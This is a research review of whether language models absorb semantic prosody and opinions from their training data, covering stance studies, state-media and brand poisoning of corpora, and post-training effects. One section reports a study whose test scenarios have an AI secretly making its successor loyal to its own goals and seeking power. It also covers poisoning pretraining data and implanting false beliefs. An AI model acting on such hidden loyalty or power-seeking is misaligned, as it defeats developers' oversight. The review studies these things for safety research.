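Chat models can pick up a word's pleasantness from the text around it, at least within one conversation. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Zero-Shot Language Learning*, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Ernie Bot 3.5 the passages that Snefjella and colleagues had written for people. In one passage, a teacher plays an instrument with an invented name at a concert. The pleasant version describes a wonderful teacher and an exciting concert, and the unpleasant version describes an annoying teacher and a horrible concert.

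Each model completed 306 separate sessions, each with 45 passages and nine invented words. The researchers rotated the words so each one appeared in pleasant passages in some sessions and in neutral or unpleasant ones in others. All four models gave the highest ratings to words from pleasant passages and the lowest to words from unpleasant ones. Wu and Wang also had the models write new sentences with the words. The sentences' automatic sentiment scores followed the same order, except that Ernie Bot's sentences for pleasant and neutral words did not clearly differ.

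The passages were still in the conversation when the models answered, so a model could refer back to the mention of the horrible concert. Its parameters had not changed, and a prosody learned in pretraining would have to be in those parameters. The models also rated the words themselves, not anything described with them.

### How much does rewording alone change an answer?

Models are sensitive to wording in general, so their judgments could differ between "caused" and "produced" even if prosody has no effect. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, measured this sensitivity with 239 political statements, such as one that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. They rewrote the statements in six ways, two that reversed the meaning and four that changed only the grammar. Four post-trained models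 then rated their agreement with each version thirty times on a scale from 1 to 7.

The table shows how far the average rating typically moved, in points on that scale, after each of the four changes in grammar. The values are root-mean-square differences, calculated from the published variances.

| Change | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active to passive, or the reverse | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
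| "It is the certificate that …" | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "What organisers should request is …" | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| "make a request for" instead of "request" | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. For example, "It is the certificate that organisers should be able to request" suggests that they should not request anything else. Replacing "request" with "make a request for", the change most like swapping near-synonyms, had the smallest effect, but it still moved ratings by a quarter to two-thirds of a point.

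These figures do not show the direction of the shifts. If a rewording raised agreement with half the statements and lowered it for the other half, the typical shift would be just as large. If prosody were the cause, the shifts should go in a consistent direction, but the study did not test for this.

Huang, Padó and Weeber also used activation patching to find where in a model the ratings diverge. They copied the model's internal activity for the original statement into its processing of the rewritten one, at the last position before the answer. Copying from the middle and later layers best restored the original rating. The same method could show where "caused" and "produced" lead to different answers. However, it finds where copying can undo the difference, which may begin earlier.

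In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) varied the question instead of the description. They had eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, judge up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. They asked about each story with different pairs of evaluative words, such as "wrong" and "right" or "oppose" and "support". When the models chose between lettered statements, the median correlation between scores from two word pairs was 0.82 for the same model and language. The correlation between different models asked with the same words was 0.72.

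The choice of evaluative words therefore mattered, but less than the choice of model. A correlation of 0.82 means that one set of scores accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other. Some disagreement is legitimate, since a person can think an act wrong without opposing it. The result does not test prosody, because the stories stayed the same. A correlation could also miss an effect of prosody entirely. If "caused" made every outcome seem exactly one point worse than "produced", the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly.

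The study is more useful as a guide to asking the question. In yes/no questions, the models favoured "no" in every language. On average, they gave a judgment 22 percentage points less often when the question stated it than when the question stated its opposite. With lettered answers, they tended to choose the second option, and also the option that repeated the question's wording. After negative questions, such as "Do you not agree?", the opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the reply in 31.3 per cent of cases, compared with 3.3 per cent after plain questions. Hauser and Schwarz asked whether endocrination was "a good thing or a bad thing", in that order. A model that tends to choose the second option would answer "bad" more often, whichever verb the question used.

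### Designing a decisive experiment

The experiment should start with a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo. Researchers could then measure each word's prosody in that text, separately for genres such as news, science and fiction. They could also test the base model and its post-trained version.

Hauser and Schwarz used nine pairs of synonyms. With so few, the correlation between differences in prosody and differences in judgment has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. With 40 pairs, about 0.31 is enough. The 307 words that Hauser and Schwarz flagged are a good place to look for more pairs. The two words in each pair should mean the same thing, be about equally common, and have almost equal valence in both people's ratings and the model's. Researchers should show that any gap in valence is small, not just that it is non-significant.

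Researchers should also check that the model treats the words as synonyms. Ivan, Ramisch and Nasr (2025), in *Evaluating Pretrained Causal Language Models for Synonymy*, found that open models with up to 10 billion parameters recognise synonyms well. Names for social groups would be poor test words. Hauser and Schwarz cite evidence that donors respond differently to charities with "Black" or "African American" in their names, but a model's reaction to these words could come from openly stated opinions about race rather than from semantic prosody.

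The words in each control pair should differ in valence and frequency by as much as those in the test pairs do, but have similar collocates. Control pairs would show how much judgments change for reasons other than prosody.

The endocrination sentence and its results are freely available online, so they may be in a model's training data. New sentences with invented outcomes avoid this problem, such as: "Over six weeks, the coating caused marked trelination of the outer layer." However, Waal and Cassani found in *Is a cute puyfred cute?* that language models represent invented words as more or less pleasant even in isolation. Each invented word should therefore appear with both verbs of a pair, and with many different pairs. Including the original endocrination sentence would provide a check, because if the verb mattered only there, the model might be repeating a published result.

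In separate conversations, the researchers should ask the model whether trelination is good or bad, how it would rate trelination on a scale, and whether it would approve the coating. They should reverse the order of the options half the time.

A base model may not answer such questions properly, but researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to "good" and "bad" as the next word. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of measure on three older models with 7 billion parameters each. The models' probabilities identified the more plausible of two sentences 71 to 97 per cent of the time, in both base and post-trained versions. When asked directly, two of the three models did no better than chance. Probabilities would therefore allow a fair comparison between the two versions. But in the base model they would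 show only what the model expects a writer to say, so researchers should also ask the post-trained model for its verdict in words.

**The measure.** The effect of a pair can be expressed as a difference in log-odds:

$$D=\ln\frac{p(\text{bad}\mid\text{caused})}{p(\text{good}\mid\text{caused})}-\ln\frac{p(\text{bad}\mid\text{produced})}{p(\text{good}\mid\text{produced})}$$

A value of 0 means that the verb made no difference. People's answers in the two endocrination experiments give values of 1.05 and 0.55. With many pairs, researchers can test whether the effect follows prosody or valence:

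$$D_i=a+b\,\Delta v_i+c\,\Delta r_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta v_i$ is the difference in collocate valence between the two words of pair $i$, $\Delta r_i$ is the difference in their own ratings, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained remainder. If prosody affects judgment, $b$ should be negative, because a word with less pleasant collocates should draw more "bad" answers. The sample size is the number of pairs, because asking about "caused" and "produced" ten thousand times would give a precise answer only about those two verbs.

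**Verbs of removal.** If a coating "alleviated" trelination, a sensible reader will conclude that trelination is bad and the coating is good. A model that judged everything in the sentence by the verb's unpleasant collocates would rate the coating lower too. Asking the model to rate both would therefore show whether it responds to the event described or only to the verb's collocates.

### What would confirm or refute the claim?

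| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Words with less pleasant collocates draw harsher verdicts in both versions, more so when the gap in prosody is larger, and control pairs show no such pattern | Strong support for the claim |
| The pattern appears in the base model only | The model learned the prosody, but post-training removed or hid its effect |
| Control pairs differ as much as test pairs | The model is sensitive to wording in general |
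| Differences follow the words' own ratings, not their collocates | The effect comes from valence, not prosody |
| The base model expects bad outcomes after "caused", but neither version's verdicts change | The model learned the prosody, but it does not affect judgment |
| The base model does not expect bad outcomes after "caused" | The model did not learn the prosody |

The last two results would refute the claim for the model tested, if the measurements were precise. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as no effect. A reasonable standard is that the whole confidence interval for the average $D$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. When "good" and "bad" are about equally likely, a $D$ of 0.1 changes the share of "bad" answers by only 2.5 percentage points.

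Even strong support would not establish that prosody itself caused the harsher verdicts, because "cause" and "produce" may differ in meaning in ways the checks miss. Training a model on invented verbs would address this. Researchers could replace "led to" in existing text with "dorved" where the outcome is bad and "pelled" where it is good. They would add the same neutral definition for both verbs, continue a small model's pretraining on the result, and then ask it about trelination. They would train a second model with the verbs swapped, in case one simply sounds worse.

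If each model judged trelination more harshly after the verb it had seen with bad outcomes, the contexts in which the verbs appeared would have caused the difference. A model might still have learned that "dorved" means "led to something bad", despite the definition. Researchers could check for this by asking it to define both verbs, though a model can repeat a definition without applying it.

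## Do opinions in the training text carry over to the model?

Researchers have trained language models on text that states opinions openly to see whether the models pick them up, and have measured how closely models' opinions match those in their training text. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with invented verbs to see whether a model picks up their prosody.

What these studies show about prosody depends on whether a model learns the opinions stated in its training text or the positive and negative words that tend to appear near a topic. If many authors argue for nuclear power, a model that learns their opinions may later argue for it too. But a model could also learn associations from texts that never say whether nuclear power is good but often mention it near "accident", "waste" and "fear". The two can conflict when, for example, an article in favour of nuclear power spends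 most of its length on accidents to show how rare they are. Training on that article would make a model more favourable to nuclear power if it learned the author's opinion, but less favourable if it learned only the word associations.

### Political documents and political answers

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the open corpora behind three families of models. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Well over 90% were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus.

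The researchers then measured stances on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, migration, and law and order. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}.$$

For example, if 75 documents are in favour and 25 are against, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one calling for free childcare on at least three days a week. They asked for a response to each statement 2,160 times, varying the wording.

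| Corpus | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation of stances (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, pretraining | OLMo 3 base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3, late pretraining | OLMo 3 base | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| RefinedWeb, pretraining | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile, pretraining | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |
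| Sample conversations, post-training | OLMo 3 after this stage | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
| Preference data, post-training | OLMo 3 after this stage | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |

The average correlation is 0.88, including a seventh pairing between the final OLMo 3 assistant and the preference data. The ratios may understate the imbalance because, in a test on news articles, the labelling method found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones.

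### What eight issues can support

Each correlation comes from only eight points, one per policy issue, however many documents lie behind them. A standard formula for the 95 per cent interval of a correlation $r$ from $n$ points is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

With eight data points, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be anything from moderate to almost perfect.

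A correlation across eight issues has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Pythia's 0.66 falls just short, though it would have been significant with ten issues. Ceron and colleagues attribute the result to Pythia's many invalid answers, which could have made its measured stances less reliable and lowered the correlation. But Pythia's interval includes 0.88, so there is no good evidence that it follows its corpus less closely than the other models.

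The high correlations may also reflect little more than a shared lean to the left. The models generally supported four policies (social welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society), opposed three (liberal economics, restrictive migration and restrictive finance) and hardly took a side on law and order. Consider these invented stances:

| | Four left-wing policies | Law and order | Three other policies |
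|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0 | −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 |
| Model | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 | −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 |

The model's order of support for the four left-wing policies is the reverse of the order in the documents. The correlation is still 0.94, because the model and the documents favor the same policies and oppose the same ones.

The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. A model would therefore match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. So Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal". To show that the documents produced the models' stances, researchers would have to change the documents and retrain the models.

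### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used more data points, drawn from 32 US Supreme Court cases on matters such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.35 is statistically significant, but opinions on related cases tend to be correlated, so they provide less evidence than 32 unrelated cases would.

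For each case, the researchers searched five open corpora for relevant documents. The search for lethal injection, for example, found 206 documents in Dolma. Llama 3 70B then scored how far each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these scores with the answers of eight post-trained models and with a survey that asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. The models' answers closely matched the corpus scores but did not correlate strongly with the survey. This counts against the idea that models simply repeat what most Americans think.

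The comparison has weaknesses. Only two of the eight models, both versions of OLMo, had certainly learned from the exact corpus the researchers examined. Llama 3 70B scored the documents and was also one of the eight models, so its leanings could have affected both the scores and the answers. Xu and colleagues checked 80 of its scores against human ratings and found a correlation of 0.68, which doesn't rule out such a slant. They also found no significant correlation between the models' answers and post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found correlations above 0.9.

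### Changing what the training text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the training text itself. They wanted to know whether writing about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users, makes a model more likely to act that way. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training text differed mainly in what it contained about AI:

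- One model learned from ordinary web text.
- For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9 per cent of the documents.
- Others learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, or about AI systems that behave well. These made up about 1 per cent of the text.
- Further versions received the synthetic documents only near the end of training.

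The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and for each of these they generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and generated no documents for them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action when the prompt identified them as an AI.

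| Training text | Articles, base model | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, base model | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Bad behaviour added in the last 1% of training | 73.5% | 47.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
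| Good behaviour added in the last 1% of training | 0.9% | 14.4% | 0.6% | 13.5% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. It remained when the prompt asked for a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. With that prompt, the model that had these documents throughout its training chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

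Documents about badly behaved AI had less predictable effects. When they appeared throughout training, the base model did slightly worse than the ordinary one on the first set of questions and about the same on the second. After post-training, it did considerably better than the ordinary model on both. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When the documents appeared only at the end, the final model did worse than the ordinary one. The effect of what a text depicts therefore depends partly on when the text appears in training and on the training that follows.

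### Objections to the alignment experiment

The synthetic documents closely resemble the questions, and some readers of an early version suspected that this explained much of the effect. No documents were written for the textbook questions, which partly answers the objection, but those questions pose similar dilemmas. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. It helped much less than the targeted documents, and they acknowledge that the main reason may be that the targeted documents are more similar to the questions. Fiction also contains a lot of scenery and plot, so it has fewer lessons about AI per word.

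A more basic objection is that a capable AI might seek power however its training text described other AIs, because power is useful for almost any goal. In that case, documents about good behaviour could improve the answers to familiar questions without reducing the danger, and make early warning signs harder to see. Multiple-choice tests on models of this size can't show whether this objection is right.

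Removing text about misbehaviour could also do harm, because the same text often explains why people disapprove of such behaviour. The results partly fit this concern. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples describe a tempting bad action that the AI then rejects.

The size of the practical benefit is also uncertain. The publicly released OLMo 3 7B, which was trained more extensively but on none of these documents, chose the misaligned action on 13.6 per cent of the article questions, about the same as the best post-trained models in the table. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. This is a greater concern for the smaller differences than for a fall from 45 to 9 per cent.

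### State media in the training text

Governments that control the press circulate much more one-sided text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64 per cent of documents in the Chinese part of an open training corpus shared long passages with news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. State media can be even more prominent in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), it makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur.

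To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date;
- a random sample of Chinese web text.

After the usual post-training in English, the models answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. The model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, so some of the change may come from the extra training in Chinese. The comparison between the two kinds of news is more informative because it shows that the events covered don't fully explain the effect of the scripted articles.

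Commercial models show a pattern that fits this result. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language if the country had a less free press. These comparisons are correlational, and speakers of different languages may have different opinions for reasons unrelated to state media.

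Some developers remove such text. The TildeOpen project filters Russian state propaganda from its pretraining data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on certain topics, so even ordinary Russian web pages on those topics are more likely to reflect the official position.

### A preference for one brand

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied much smaller amounts of text. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a few passages promoting one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to new sentences favouring one company or the other.

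Without the added passages, the largest base model preferred the promoted company in 52.5 per cent of comparisons. This rose to 71.5 per cent when the passages made up 0.1 per cent of the text, and to 63.7 per cent when they made up only 0.001 per cent. Most of the effect disappeared after training on sample conversations, which contained none of the promotional material. An increase of 19 percentage points shrank to less than 3 in the largest model and to about 7 in the smallest.

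In the alignment experiment, by contrast, much of the effect survived post-training. Quantity can't fully explain the difference. Tice and colleagues usually added about ten times the highest share of text used here, but their documents also had a lasting effect when they came at the end of pretraining and made up only about 0.1 per cent of all the text. The subject and the content of the post-training could also matter.

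### Opinions or company?

Most of these results could come from opinions stated in the training text, from the positive or negative words that appear near a term, or from both. Writers who support a policy usually describe it in pleasant words, so the correlations found by Ceron and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues cannot separate the two. Researchers could start by calculating the collocate valence of each policy's name (how positive or negative the words around it are) in the same documents, then checking whether it predicts the models' answers better than the writers' stances do. Eight issues are too few for this, but the 239 individual statements might be enough.

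The state media experiment has the same problem. Scripted articles praise the government, and they also place its leaders' names near pleasant words. Matching the articles by topic and date controls for neither. One difference between the models' answers does seem to come from a claim stated in the articles. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on scripted news answered that it was not and referred to "people's democracy". But this is a single example, and the articles may have surrounded such a claim with pleasant words too.

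The effect's spread between languages could also reflect either semantic prosody or claims asserted in the training text. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, in order of how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. Semantic prosody belongs to particular words, so it might well spread through shared tokens. But models' answers to factual questions also agree more between languages that share vocabulary, so an asserted claim could spread in the same way.

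The brand experiment suggests that models learn from what a text asserts, and not only from which words appear near a name. In a sentence such as "Citroen offers better comfort than Renault", both names appear near "better" and "comfort". A simple count of nearby words would therefore treat the two brands much the same, yet the models came to favour Citroen. The experiment does not fully separate the two explanations, because the passages often go on to praise Citroen alone, which gives it more mentions and more positive words nearby.

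The number of times a subject is mentioned could affect a model's opinion of it, whether or not the mentions are favorable. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 2,000 people, places, products and other subjects, and found that models' judgments of a subject's popularity depend mainly on how often the pretraining corpus mentions it. A model might use popularity as a guide to quality, although the two are different.

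The alignment documents also suggest that models learn more than which words appear together. The documents about good behaviour explain why the AI avoided the bad alternative, so words such as "deceive" probably appear in both sets. The sets differ mainly in which action the AI takes, yet they pushed the base models in opposite directions. But nobody has reported how positive or negative the words near "AI" are in each set, and the documents about good behaviour may well contain more pleasant words.

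Tice and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the words that surround a name. They invented a name, made it a new token, and gave it to an admirable character in 28,872 stories, so a model encountered it only in favourable settings. When told in the prompt that it was this character, the model chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. But the researchers had also removed discussion of AI from this model's training text, which by itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices. The stories also describe the character's good deeds, so the model could have learned what the character does, not just which words surround its name.

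### Good outcomes without moral instructions

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) is the closest existing study to a test of evaluative company. It used generated documents in which concern for animal welfare repeatedly appears alongside good results, such as efficiency and innovation. The documents contain no instructions to care about animals. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 of these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about animals, such as how to deal with wildlife in a city.

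| Further training on ordinary conversations | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger effect than the answers at first, but this advantage disappeared after 5,000 ordinary examples. The comparison also favours the documents, which contained 5.12 million relevant tokens, compared with only 0.19 million in the answers. A fairer comparison used a control model trained on documents about urban density, which the researchers had produced in the same way. The model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7 per cent, compared with 44.8 for the control. It also showed more compassion for people, whom the animal documents never mentioned.

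So text can change a model's value judgments without containing moral instructions, but these documents still contain assertions. The template for one set includes the claim that welfare considerations are fundamental to the best outcomes, and the template for another includes the claim that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. A model could learn these claims and apply them without responding to the words that usually appear near "animal" or "welfare". The word "cause" is different, because hardly anyone writes that causing things leads to bad results.

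Assertions may also influence a model partly through repetition. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how to implant false facts by training on synthetic documents, found that consistency between documents mattered a great deal, while the credibility of the people and institutions making the claims mattered little. If repetition does play this role, learning an assertion is partly like learning which words a word usually appears with, since both depend on a pattern that recurs across many texts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, however, found that references to trusted institutions were especially effective. They measured compassion rather than belief in facts, which may explain the difference.

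### A corpus edit that could separate them

Researchers could start with Waight and colleagues' scripted articles. They could make one version that removes every sentence assessing the government but keeps the reports of rescues, good harvests and medals around its name, and a second that keeps the assessments but replaces those reports with neutral ones. If training on the first version still made a model more favourable to the government, open praise could not be the explanation. However, the model might still infer from so many successes that the government is competent, so real news can't completely isolate the effect of the words that appear near its name.

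Invented names would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could add passages about fictional policies to ordinary training text and vary the opinion and the setting independently:

| Opinion | Pleasant setting | Unpleasant setting |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | At the wedding, the guests agreed that the Belnor scheme should continue. | At the funeral, the mourners agreed that the Belnor scheme should continue. |
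| Against | At the wedding, the guests agreed that the Belnor scheme should end. | At the funeral, the mourners agreed that the Belnor scheme should end. |
| None | At the wedding, the guests discussed the Belnor scheme. | At the funeral, the mourners discussed the Belnor scheme. |

Each name would appear in only one of the six kinds of passage, with many different settings and wordings. The researchers would train several models, changing which names go with which kind of passage each time. Every name would appear equally often, so familiarity could not explain the results. The settings should have no plausible connection with the policy, because a policy discussed only at miners' funerals might reasonably seem dangerous.

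The experiment could use small models, which *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes as a cheap way to test changes to pretraining data. That paper measures the sentiment of sentences containing particular topic words, and the same measurement could confirm that the settings differ as intended. The researchers would then ask each model whether a town should adopt the scheme, without mentioning a wedding or funeral, and repeat the test after post-training.

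Suppose that a model rates the schemes from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good) and gives these invented averages:

| Opinion | Pleasant setting | Unpleasant setting |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Against | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| None | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The stated opinion then changes the rating by 2.6 points. The setting changes it by 0.4 points when the passages contain an opinion and by 1 point when they do not. That would resemble the result for people, whose judgments depended on whether they read "caused" or "produced" mainly when they knew little else about the outcome. The bottom row is closest to ordinary uses of "cause". If its two ratings were the same in an experiment large enough to detect a small difference, the effects of propaganda and of stories about AI would be poor evidence that models also turn semantic prosody into value judgments.

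## What does post-training do to learned preferences?

A base model that learned to expect bad outcomes after "caused" would still go through post-training before most people used it. Nobody appears to have measured how that training affects the prosody a model has learned for a word. The available studies instead show what post-training can do to preferences in openly stated opinions, group stereotypes and the tone of film reviews.

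### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers. The model learns to give each token of a sample answer a higher probability, just as it learned to predict text in pretraining. If half the sample answers to a question are "yes" and half are "no", the model scores best by giving each a probability of 50 per cent.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In a popular version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the penalty for each pair is

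$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta D}},\qquad D=\ln\frac{p(\text{preferred})}{p_0(\text{preferred})}-\ln\frac{p(\text{rejected})}{p_0(\text{rejected})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, $p_0$ is the probability it assigned when this stage began, and $\beta$ is a constant, often about 0.1. $D$ measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer. Only differences between the two answers matter, so if both say that a drug "caused" an outcome, the model learns little about the verb from the pair.

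In reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own and a program or another model scores them. One method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{SD}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If six of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, $A_i$ is about 0.58 for each of the six and −1.73 for each of the two. If all eight answers are the same, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Reward training can only build on answers the model already gives some of the time.

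### Eleven mixtures of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how these methods respond when the training data favours one group's opinions. They took questions from American opinion surveys and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

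The researchers rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each for training and kept the other half for testing. They made eleven versions of the training data, varying the share of the first group's answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths. Each path began with imitation, and four continued with preference training, reward training, or both in either order. In these longer paths, the earlier stages normally used a balanced mixture, and only the last stage varied.

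If $n_1$ of a model's answers match the first group and $n_2$ match the second, its agreement with the first group is

$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}.$$

Answers that match neither group do not count. The amplification score is $\text{Agr}-p$ when the first group's share of the training data, $p$, is above one half, and $p-\text{Agr}$ when it is below. Suppose 70 per cent of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 test questions, the model gives 68 Democratic answers, 12 Republican ones and 20 that match neither. $\text{Agr}$ is then 68/80, or 0.85, so the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.85 − 0.70, or 0.15.

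The table shows the average amplification in percentage points over the three models and three comparisons, calculated from the published results.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| imitation, preferences | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| imitation, rewards | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| imitation, preferences, rewards | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| imitation, rewards, preferences | 12.9 | −8.8 |

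The highest possible average is 25, for a model that always sides with the larger group. A model that agreed equally with both groups regardless of its training data would score −25. On new questions, the models leaned towards the group that was better represented in training, but by less than the training data did, which is why their scores were negative. Their agreement changed mostly as the mixture went from 30 to 70 per cent and then levelled off.

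On the questions covered in training, the pattern also appeared when the researchers started from instruction-tuned models. It persisted when the models were trained by imitation alone, even if general-knowledge examples outnumbered opinion examples five to one.

### Why a small majority can produce a strong lean

Part of the amplification comes from counting only a model's most likely answer. If a model learned odds of exactly 70 to 30 on every question, its most likely answer would always be the majority one, so its agreement would be 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification fell, most of all for imitation, but did not disappear.

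Preference training can also amplify an imbalance directly. If a share $p$ of the pairs prefers one answer and the rest prefer the other, the DPO penalty is lowest when the model has moved towards the first answer by

$$D=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, $D$ is about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by nearly 5,000. Training usually stops well before $D$ gets this large, but a modest majority still shifts the model substantially toward the majority answer.

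Reasoning before answering greatly reduced the amplification. Agreement then followed the training mixture fairly closely, so the models still learned which group's opinions were more common. These models' training data also included written reasons for each answer, in the same proportions as the opinions, so the result does not show that reasoning makes a model independent of its training data.

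A further check raises doubts about whether the models had learned opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers in place, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. A model that had come to support a policy should choose the supportive answer wherever it appears. They conclude that the models had learned preferences for option labels. Instruction-tuned models without this opinion training were also sensitive to the order, so the problem is not limited to this experiment. But a preference that reverses with the order of the options does not meet the requirement that a value judgment be stable.

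### Removing a preference

To test whether further training could undo a preference, the researchers started with eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. They then trained the models on a second round of imitation data, and each model came to agree equally with both parties at some mixture between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic.

Preference training on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, because the formula for $D$ gives a best value of zero, meaning no movement, when $p$ is one half. Imitation on such data has a fixed target of equal probabilities, whereas preference training's target is relative to the model's starting point. Undoing a strong preference required training data with a clear majority of opposing answers.

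Combining preference and reward training made existing imbalances even harder to remove in most cases. When preference training came first, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 Qwen models and 8 OLMo models never reached equal agreement, whatever the final mixture. This order preserved existing imbalances the most, although it amplified new ones the least. Preference training tends to make a model confident in one answer, so the eight answers it writes for reward training may all be the same.

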